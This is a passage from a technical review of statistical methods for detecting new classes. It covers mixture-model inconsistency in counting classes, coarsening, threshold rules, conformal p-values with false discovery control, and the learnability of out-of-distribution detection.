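Over repeated runs with the items in different orders, the new method produced an average of about six clusters for the four missing types, while the earlier method produced about 14. Both methods were 91% accurate on the 24 known types. To calculate accuracy on the missing types, Dundar and colleagues used the true labels to decide which clusters belonged together. A laboratory without those labels would see about six apparent new types and have to examine all six to learn that there were only four, which is still far less work than examining 14.

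In *Open-World Classification with Bayesian Gaussian Mixture Models*, Clarke, Grabowicz and Jensen (2025) require a minimum number of items before adding a class. For each batch, their method builds one candidate component from all the items, giving more weight to those that fit the existing classes poorly, and refines it with a version of EM. It then adds up the items' probabilities of belonging to the candidate and keeps it only if the total reaches a threshold.

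They tested this on handwritten digits, with 500 images of each of three known digits in a batch and between 50 and 1,000 images of a fourth. With the threshold at 75, the method rarely added a class when the batch contained no new digit. But a new class with only 50 images can't reach that threshold unless images of other digits are grouped with it. In a second test, new classes appeared in a stream of simulated data, and the method was nearly as accurate as a model trained with labels for every class. However, each simulated class followed an exact bell curve, as the method assumes.

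### Counting classes from a network's features

In deep learning, sorting unlabelled images into known classes and an unknown number of new ones is often called generalized category discovery. One way to choose the number of new classes is to repeat the clustering for a range of values and score each result. In *Adapt via Bayesian Nonparametric Clustering*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) object that this means running the clustering many times, and that choosing the range already requires a rough idea of the answer.

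In a harder version of the problem, the user has a trained classifier but not its training data, and the new images differ in style from the training images. One method for this case first finds the images whose features point most nearly in the direction the classifier associates with a known class, and uses them as fixed examples of the known classes. A Dirichlet process mixture then assigns each remaining image to a known class or a new cluster. The method retrains the network to make the clusters tighter and repeats the process.

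Wang and colleagues measured how well the resulting groups match the true classes with normalised mutual information, which is 100% for a perfect match and near zero for unrelated groupings. They also tried adding a Dirichlet process mixture to the output of an existing detector, GLC, that puts all new images in a single "unknown" group:

| Dataset | New classes | Estimated number | Match, full method | Match, GLC plus mixture |
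|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 11 | Close | 78.9% | 78.4% |
| VisDA | 3 | Close | 46.9% | 48.1% |
| Office-Home | 50 | Too low | 64.0% | 61.6% |

The VisDA results show that a method can get the number of classes about right and still group the images poorly. The count on Office-Home may be low partly because Wang and colleagues included only clusters with more than 1% of the images. The unlabelled data has 60 classes, so an average class has 1.7% of the images, and smaller ones could easily fall below the cut-off. Combining clustering with retraining worked only modestly better than clustering the output of GLC afterwards, and no better on VisDA.

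### Why more data can produce more classes

The number of classes estimated by a Dirichlet process mixture generally doesn't settle as data accumulate, even when the assumed shape of each class is exactly right. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, consider data from a single standard bell curve and a model whose clusters are all bell curves of the correct width. As the data grow, the probability the model assigns to there being just one cluster goes to zero.

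Even when all n items come from one class, the probability of a single cluster doesn't approach 1 as n grows. Under the Chinese restaurant rule, before seeing the data, splitting off one particular item is α/(n − 1) times as probable as keeping all n together. Any of the n items could be the one split off, so the total is about α. The likelihood doesn't lower this total on average, because the ratio of an item's density under a new cluster to its density under the old one averages 1 over items from the class. With α = 1, splitting off one item is therefore about as probable as keeping all n together, however large n becomes.

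*Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013), also by Miller and Harrison, extends the result to many other component shapes and to the more general rule with a discount. A mixture with a finite but unknown number of components doesn't have this problem, because its prior makes a component with only one item out of n increasingly unlikely as n grows. Nobile (1994) showed that such a model finds the right number if the component shape is right, according to *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022).

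A finite mixture also fails if it assumes the wrong shape for the classes. Suppose a single class is slightly skewed to the right (a gamma distribution with shape 16). The best-fitting bell curve then loses about 0.021 nats per item compared with the true distribution. Suppose also that each additional bell curve recovers 90% of the remaining loss.

| Number of bell curves | Gain per item from the last one | Items needed before BIC selects it |
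|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.019 nats | about 500 |
| 3 | 0.0019 nats | about 7,000 |
| 4 | 0.00019 nats | about 90,000 |

The gain in fit grows in proportion to the number of items, while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of that number, so any lasting improvement, however small, eventually outweighs the penalty. Someone with 10,000 items would count three classes even though there is only one.

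Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, prove that if the true distribution isn't exactly a mixture of components with the assumed shape, the probability of any particular number of components goes to zero as data accumulate. Their proof assumes that such mixtures can approximate the true distribution as closely as one likes, so the fitted distribution approaches it as data accumulate. Mixtures with at most k components can't come arbitrarily close to it, so the fit eventually needs more than k components, whatever k is. If the user sets a maximum, the estimate typically ends up at that maximum.

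The effect appears at realistic sample sizes. On data from one or two bell curves, the model found the right number. On data from Laplace distributions, the number kept rising as the sample grew from 50 to 10,000 items. It also kept rising when only 1% of the data came from a Laplace distribution. On gene activity data from mouse brain cells, the model found the accepted number of cell types with 100 cells, then more and more as the sample grew towards 3,008.

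Denti, Wang and their colleagues ignore small clusters. This helps with the stray items that a Dirichlet process splits off, but not much when the model assumes the wrong shape for a class, because the extra components can be large. In the skewed class, one bell curve might cover the main body and another the long tail.

### Tolerating small errors in shape

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, propose a model that only has to match the data approximately. An ordinary Bayesian calculation treats the observed data as an exact sample from the model. Theirs assumes that the observed data are close to such a sample, where the user sets how close. In practice, this nearly amounts to tempering the likelihood, with a power that depends on the sample size:

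ζ = 1 / (1 + n/c)

where n is the number of items and c is a number the user chooses. The data count as nζ items, which is close to n for small samples and never exceeds c. With c = 100, a sample of 10,000 items counts as 99.

Miller and Dunson tested this on data from two skewed groups of equal size. The ordinary method, using bell curves, found more components as the sample grew to 10,000. With c = 100, the coarsened method consistently favoured two. They also analysed the speeds of 4,215 galaxies, which look like three or four large groups. With c between about 100 and 500, the coarsened method's components roughly matched those groups, while the ordinary method split them into many small pieces.

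*Coarsened mixtures of hierarchical skew normal kernels for flow cytometry analyses* (2020) applies coarsening to flow cytometry, which measures very large numbers of individual cells. Groups of cells rarely match a standard shape, and with so many cells even a slight mismatch matters.

Coarsening can also hide a small new class. Suppose 99% of a batch of 10,000 follows N(0,1), a known class, and 1% follows N(4,1). Adding a component for the 100 new items raises the log-likelihood by about 320 nats, far more than the BIC penalty of 14. With c = 100, the gain shrinks to about 3 nats and the penalty to 7, so the new class no longer gets its own component. By the same rough calculation, a c of 300 to 500 would detect this class and still treat the skewed class above as one. But choosing that range requires knowing how skewed the known class is and how large the new one is. Miller and Dunson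 give no method for learning c from the data, and suggest trying several values to see the groups at different levels of detail.

### Classes, subclasses and artefacts

Another remedy is to model each class as several bell curves, so that there can be fewer classes than curves. *From here to infinity* describes 7,932 cells that experts had sorted by hand into four groups. A model that built each cluster from several bell curves found four clusters and misclassified 3% of the cells. Cai and colleagues caution that nobody has worked out how the estimated number of clusters in such models changes as data accumulate.

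One can also merge components after fitting. *Hierarchical Modeling for Rare Event Detection and Cell Subset Alignment* mentions joining components that share a mode, meaning that together they form a single hump. This would correctly join the body and tail of the skewed class. But it would also join two different classes if they are equally common bell curves of the same width with centres within two standard deviations of each other, because these form a single hump too. A rare class has to be much further away to form its own hump. The 1% of items centred at 4 in the last example don't form one, so this rule would merge them into the known class.

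Labels help identify components that are artefacts of known classes. If the tail of a skewed known class becomes a separate component, that component should contain labelled items in about the usual proportion. This check works only if labels are missing at random, and they were not for the noisy stars in the Sloan survey. It also can't show whether two components without labels are one new class or two.

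Refitting the model to smaller random subsets of the data can help show whether a component is a new class. If the component appears only in the larger samples and divides an existing group, it is probably correcting the shape of that group. If it appears in a previously almost empty region, it could be a rare class that the smaller samples missed.

Some components are real divisions within a class. In the Sloan study, two components, one redder and one bluer, held 81% of the galaxies, which matches a division astronomers had already found by other means. Whether these count as one class or two depends on what the classification is for. Astronomers who only need to separate galaxies from stars can treat them as one, while those studying how galaxies differ would keep them apart.

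## How many false alarms must be accepted to catch a new class?

How many false alarms to accept depends on how much the scores of new and known items overlap, how rare new items are, and how harmful misses and false alarms are. Lowering a detector's threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and there are two standard rules for choosing the threshold.

### Two rules for setting a threshold

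The Neyman–Pearson rule fixes the false alarm rate at a level α and catches as many new items as possible within it:

maximise P(flag | new) subject to P(flag | known) ≤ α

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the rule with the highest detection rate for a given false-alarm limit flags x when the density ratio r(x) = p(x | new) / p(x | known) exceeds a cut-off. In the earlier example with N(0,1) and N(2,1), lowering the false-alarm limit from 5% to 1% reduces the detection rate from 64% to 37%, and a limit of 0.1% reduces it to 14%.

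Kalan and Kpotufe (2024), in *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification*, study how many examples of the new class are needed to learn a good rule when the distribution of known items is available. If the score is fixed and only its threshold must be chosen, no examples are needed, because the best threshold is the lowest one that keeps false alarms within α. If the rule comes from a richer family, the excess misses in the worst case usually shrink only as √(d/n), where n is the number of new-class examples and d measures the family's flexibility. So someone without examples of the new class can set the threshold correctly for a given score, but generally can't tell which score to use.

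The cost rule flags an item when ignoring it would have the higher expected cost:

P(new | x) × C_miss > P(known | x) × C_alarm

where C_miss is the cost of missing a new item and C_alarm is the cost of a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, with prevalence π, this is the same as

r(x) > (C_alarm / C_miss) × (1 − π) / π

The false alarm rate is now a result of the rule rather than something the user picks. In the same example:

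| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Flag above | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | x = 0.14 | 44% | 97% |
| 1% | 50 | x = 1.34 | 9% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 50 | x = 2.50 | 0.6% | 31% |
| 1% | 1 | x = 3.30 | 0.05% | 10% |

Using the customary 5% false alarm rate therefore implies a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, whether or not anyone has made one. In this example, it amounts to treating a miss as 27 times as bad as a false alarm if 1% of items are new, and 275 times as bad if 0.1% are.

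### Most flags can be wrong

The share of flags that are correct is

π × detection rate / [π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false alarm rate]

Suppose a very good detector catches 86% of new items while flagging 0.21% of known ones. On lookalike classes, about the best a leading image classifier could do was catch 35% of new items while flagging 5% of known ones.

| Prevalence | Correct flags, very good detector | Correct flags, lookalike detector |
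|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 44% |
| 1% | 81% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 29% | 0.7% |

In a batch of 10,000 items with 100 new ones, the second detector flags 35 new items and 495 known ones. Someone has to check all 530 flagged items to find the 35 new ones, and the detector misses the other 65.

For at least half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate can't exceed the detection rate times π/(1 − π), where π is the prevalence of the new class. At 1% prevalence, even a detector that catches every example of the new class needs a false alarm rate of about 1% or less. At 0.1% prevalence, the limit is about 0.1%, far below the rates in most published comparisons.

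The AUROC does not reflect this problem because it measures how often a new item ranks above a known one, regardless of how many known items there are. In the main BADAC experiment, isolation forest had an AUROC of 0.89. The test set had about 150 new curves and 14,850 known ones, so on average, about 1,600 known curves ranked above each new one. A user who examined the top 150 curves could easily find none of the new ones.

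Roberts and colleagues proposed the rank-weighted score to measure the top of the list directly. The user chooses N, the number of new items expected in the batch, and takes the N items that the detector ranks as most novel. The item in first place has a weight of N, the next N − 1, and so on down to 1. The score adds up the weights of the items that really are new and divides by the largest possible total:

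rank-weighted score = [N × I₁ + (N − 1) × I₂ + … + 1 × I_N] / [N(N + 1)/2]

where I_i is 1 if the item in place i is new and 0 otherwise. With N = 4, a list that is right in places 1, 2 and 4 scores (4 + 3 + 1)/10 = 0.8. A list that is right in places 2, 3 and 4 scores 0.6, although it contains the same number of new items. The weighting favours detectors that put the new items first, which matters when each check takes time or money.

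| Experiment | BADAC, AUROC / rank-weighted | Local outlier factor | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of curve | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.89 / 0.02 |
| Narrow spikes | 0.91 / 0.59 | 0.90 / 0.63 | 0.80 / 0.14 |
| A fifth of errors too large | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.84 / 0.18 | 0.84 / 0.10 |
| Correlated noise | 0.97 / 0.84 | 0.96 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.03 |

A random ranking would score about 0.01 here, so isolation forest's 0.02 on the new kinds of curve is close to useless. Local outlier factor had nearly the same AUROC on the spikes, 0.90, but a rank-weighted score of 0.63. The rank-weighted score depends on prevalence, so a result from a batch with 1% new items doesn't apply to one with 0.1%.

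### From scores to p-values

A raw novelty score doesn't come with a false alarm rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, show how to attach one to any detector. Train the detector on some of the known items and hold back n others, the calibration set. Then compute the novelty score of every held-back item and of the item in question. The conformal p-value is

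p = (1 + number of calibration items that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

With 99 calibration items, a test item that scores higher than all of them gets a p-value of 0.01, and one with four calibration items scoring at least as high gets 0.05. A test item from a known class is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 items, so its p-value is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. This limit on false alarms holds even for a useless detector, though such a detector catches hardly any items from new classes.

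The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, and a user has only one. If the target is 10% and there are 100 calibration items, the actual false alarm rate has about a one in 20 chance of exceeding 15%. With 1,600 items, the chance of exceeding even 12% is below 1%. Low targets need much more data, because the relative error in the false alarm rate is roughly 1/√(nα), where n is the number of calibration items and α is the target rate. Keeping the actual rate within about a tenth of a 0.1% target takes about 100,000 calibration items.

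Bates and colleagues also give adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration items, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so the stronger guarantee results in fewer detections.

### Limiting the share of false flags

A user with a whole batch to check may care less about the false alarm rate than about how many flags will be wrong. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged items that are really known, counting a batch without flags as zero. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps it below a chosen level α in three steps:

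1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m.
3. Flag the first k items.

Here is a batch of ten items with α = 20%:

| Place k | p-value | Limit, 0.2 × k/10 | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.06 | No |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.08 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.12 | No |
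| 7 to 10 | 0.38 or more | 0.14 to 0.20 | No |

The fifth item is the last one within its limit, so the procedure flags the first five, including the third. The fifth item's limit is 0.10. Even if all ten items were from known classes, only one on average would have a p-value that low, and one wrong flag in five is 20%.

The usual proof assumes independent p-values, but conformal p-values all depend on the same calibration set, so an unlucky set makes them too small or too large together. Bates and colleagues prove that, despite this dependence, the false discovery rate is at most α times the share of known items in the batch.

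Other ways of combining the p-values are less safe. Fisher's method adds up their logarithms to test whether a batch contains anything new. If the batch is three times the size of the calibration set and both are large, the test raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Bates and colleagues derive a correction for this.

The procedure limits false discoveries but doesn't ensure any true ones, and with a poor score it flags little or nothing. The calibration set also has to be large, because with n calibration items no p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1). To flag a single item among 10,000 at a false discovery rate of 10%, the user needs about 100,000 calibration items. If 100 of the 10,000 are to be flagged, about 1,000 are enough. In a batch with no new items, every flag is false, so the guarantee means only that at most a share α of such batches will produce any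 flags.

When many items are new, the procedure is stricter than it has to be. If 30% of a batch is new, a target of 10% gives an actual rate of at most 7%. Users can estimate the share of known items from the number of large p-values, which come mostly from known items, and raise the target to match. *On min-Storey estimators for multiple testing and conformal novelty detection* (Gao and Roquain, 2026) introduces estimators that keep the guarantee and proves that these estimators have an optimal detection property for a broad range of new classes.

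The false discovery rate is also an average, so the share of flags that are false can be higher in a particular batch. Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain (2024), in *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores*, work out the joint distribution of the p-values and derive upper limits on that share. The limits hold with a chosen probability for all thresholds at once, so the user can pick a threshold after seeing the data. Their basic bound is loose when new items are rare. With 1,000 calibration items and 1,000 known items in the batch, it allows the false alarm rate to be almost 7 percentage points above its target, at 95% confidence.

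### Learning the score from the batch

Bates and colleagues' detectors learn only from known items, so they can't find out which features matter for the new class. AdaDetect, which Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee*, learns this from the unlabelled batch without losing the false discovery guarantee. It works as follows:

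1. Split the known items into a training part and a calibration part.
2. Mix the calibration part with the unlabelled batch.
3. Train an ordinary classifier to tell the training part from the mixture.
4. Use the classifier's probability of "mixture" as the novelty score.
5. Compute p-values against the calibration items and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

New items occur only in the mixture, so the classifier can succeed only by learning what distinguishes them. If a share γ of the mixture is new, the density of the mixture divided by that of the known items is

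1 − γ + γ r(x)

This rises with r(x), so a classifier that learns it perfectly ranks items in the same order as the ideal ratio. The guarantee still holds because the classifier never learns which items in the mixture are calibration items, so it treats them the same way as known items from the batch.

Marandon and colleagues tested the method on batches of 1,000 items, of which 100 were new, with 5,000 known items and a target false discovery rate of 10%. The table gives average detection rates over 100 runs. For every method in the table, on average 10% or less of the flagged items were false alarms.

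| Data | Isolation forest, known items only | AdaDetect, random forest | Best version of AdaDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 45% | 99% | 99% |
| Credit card | 39% | 85% | 85% |
| KDDCup99 (network intrusions) | 56% | 99% | 99% |
| Mammography | 5% | 48% | 48% |
| Musk | 0% | 4% | 40% |
| Handwritten 9s among 4s | 0% | 3% | 93% |

The gains are large, but the last column shows the best classifier chosen with hindsight, and the choice strongly affects the results. On the handwritten digits, a network suited to images caught 93% of the 9s. A similar network trained only on 4s caught 3%, so most of the gain came from learning from the batch rather than from better features. Marandon and colleagues offer a version that chooses a classifier automatically and keeps the guarantee.

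These batches were also fairly easy in one respect, because a tenth of the items were new. When new items are very rare, the classifier has few examples to learn from, and a detector trained only on known items may do better. The result also depends on how the known items are split, so a careless or dishonest user could try several splits and report the best.

### When known items change

All these guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration items with the known items in the batch wouldn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this assumption, but background shift violates it.

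Suppose the novelty scores of known items follow N(0,1) in the calibration set, but fog raises them all by 1 in use. A threshold set for 5% false alarms now flags 26% of known items. With a large calibration set and a target of 10%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would flag nearly 80 items in a batch of 1,000 known items, all of them falsely. If its guarantee held, it would flag nothing in at least nine out of ten such batches. AdaDetect could do even worse, because its classifier would learn to recognise fog.

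Fog and a new class can both make p-values small, and they can't be told apart from the p-values alone. A fresh set of labelled known items from the setting of use can help, because their p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 if fog has no effect. Marandon and colleagues point out that differences among the known items can also break the assumption, for instance when the items come from several sources. They suggest treating the sources as a single mixture, which works only if the calibration data and the data in use contain them in the same proportions.

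Some recent work adapts the comparison to each item. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) computes localised p-values. The plain Benjamini–Hochberg procedure loses its guarantee with these p-values, so the paper uses a further calibration step to restore exact control. Software is also appearing, such as the package nonconform, which *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) presents as a replacement for rule-of-thumb thresholds.

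### Guaranteeing detection

In a safety application, the user may instead want a guarantee about how many new items are missed. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) provides one for users who have a clean set of known items, an unlabelled batch, and an upper limit on the share of new items in that batch.

Let F_known(t), F_batch(t) and F_new(t) be the shares of known items, batch items and new items that score at or below t. The batch is a mixture, so

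F_new(t) = [F_batch(t) − (1 − π) F_known(t)] / π

The method chooses the highest threshold at which this estimate of the miss rate stays within the target. Suppose π is 10%, and that 96% of known items and 87% of the batch score below some threshold. The estimated miss rate is (0.87 − 0.9 × 0.96)/0.1 = 6%, and the false alarm rate is 4%.

Dividing by π magnifies sampling errors. If the batch figure were 87.5% instead of 87%, the estimated miss rate would be 11%. The data needed for the guarantee therefore grows roughly as 1/π². Under the formula, we need about 315,000 items in each set when π is 10%, and about 35 million when π is 1%, to be 95% sure that the true miss rate is within 5 percentage points of the target.

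The formula greatly overestimates how much data is needed. In one simulation with π at 10%, sets of 10,000 items achieved a detection rate that the formula would have required more than 860,000 items to guarantee. But small sets fell short of the target. When the target was 98%, each set had 100 items and only 1% of the batch was new, the average detection rate was 71%.

On six standard datasets, aiming to catch 95% of new items led to false alarm rates between 3.6% and 26.9%, depending on the dataset and the share of new items. The guarantee on the catch rate holds even for a poor detector, but a poor detector raises more false alarms.

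A user who doesn't know the share of new items can enter an upper limit, but setting it too high can add many false alarms. If the user in the example above assumed 12% instead of 10%, the estimated miss rate at the same threshold would rise from 6% to 21%, and the threshold would have to come down. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, overestimating the share by up to one percentage point raised the detection rate by 1 to 5 points and the false alarm rate by 1 to 34 points.

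Some limit is unavoidable, because a batch that looks exactly like the known data could still contain new items. Liu and colleagues also assume that future new items will resemble those already in the batch. Their guarantee still holds if the share of new items changes, but not if a different new class appears or an opponent adapts.

### When detection is learnable at all

Without a batch, a detector has only known items to learn from. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when that is enough. They count detection as learnable if some algorithm, given enough known data, comes arbitrarily close to the best rule available, whatever the new class turns out to be. They judge rules either by AUROC or by a weighted error,

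(1 − α) × error on known items + α × miss rate on new items

and usually require success for every weight α, since the share of new items is unknown.

They prove that this is impossible in general when known and new items can overlap. The same bell curves show why. If the new class could follow either N(2,1) or N(−2,1), the rule that catches 64% of new items in the first case would catch almost none in the second. Flagging both tails catches 52% in either case. More known data can't close this 12-point gap, because known items follow the same distribution in both cases.

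Ruling out overlap is not enough either. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove this even for a weaker standard, under which the amount of data needed may differ from case to case without any common limit. However many known items a detector has seen, a new class could occupy the gaps between them. They then look for extra assumptions that make detection learnable:

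| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Learnable? | Does one sample size work for all cases? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap wider than τ between known and new items | Yes | If the known region has a limited size |
| Known or new items have a smooth density | Yes | If the known region has a limited size |
| The known region is convex (no dents or holes) | Not with two or more features | No |
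| The known region is convex and known items have a density | Yes | No |

When the gap between known and new items is wider than τ, nearest-neighbour distance with a fixed threshold accepts any item within τ of a training item and flags everything else. It never misses a new item, and its false alarms disappear as training items fill the known region, but filling that region can take an enormous amount of data. If known items are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1 and τ is 0.1, a few hundred well-placed training items would cover it. With 20 features instead of two, it would take more than 10²⁰ items.

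Real data usually occupy a much smaller part of the space, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because the data and benchmarks have convenient properties like these. Fang and colleagues likewise find that detection can be learned when the new images clearly differ from the known ones in content and style, and conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Neither result helps when a new class's features fall among those of a known class, as the dogs' did among the cats'. Catching more new items with the same features as known ones then requires accepting more false alarms.
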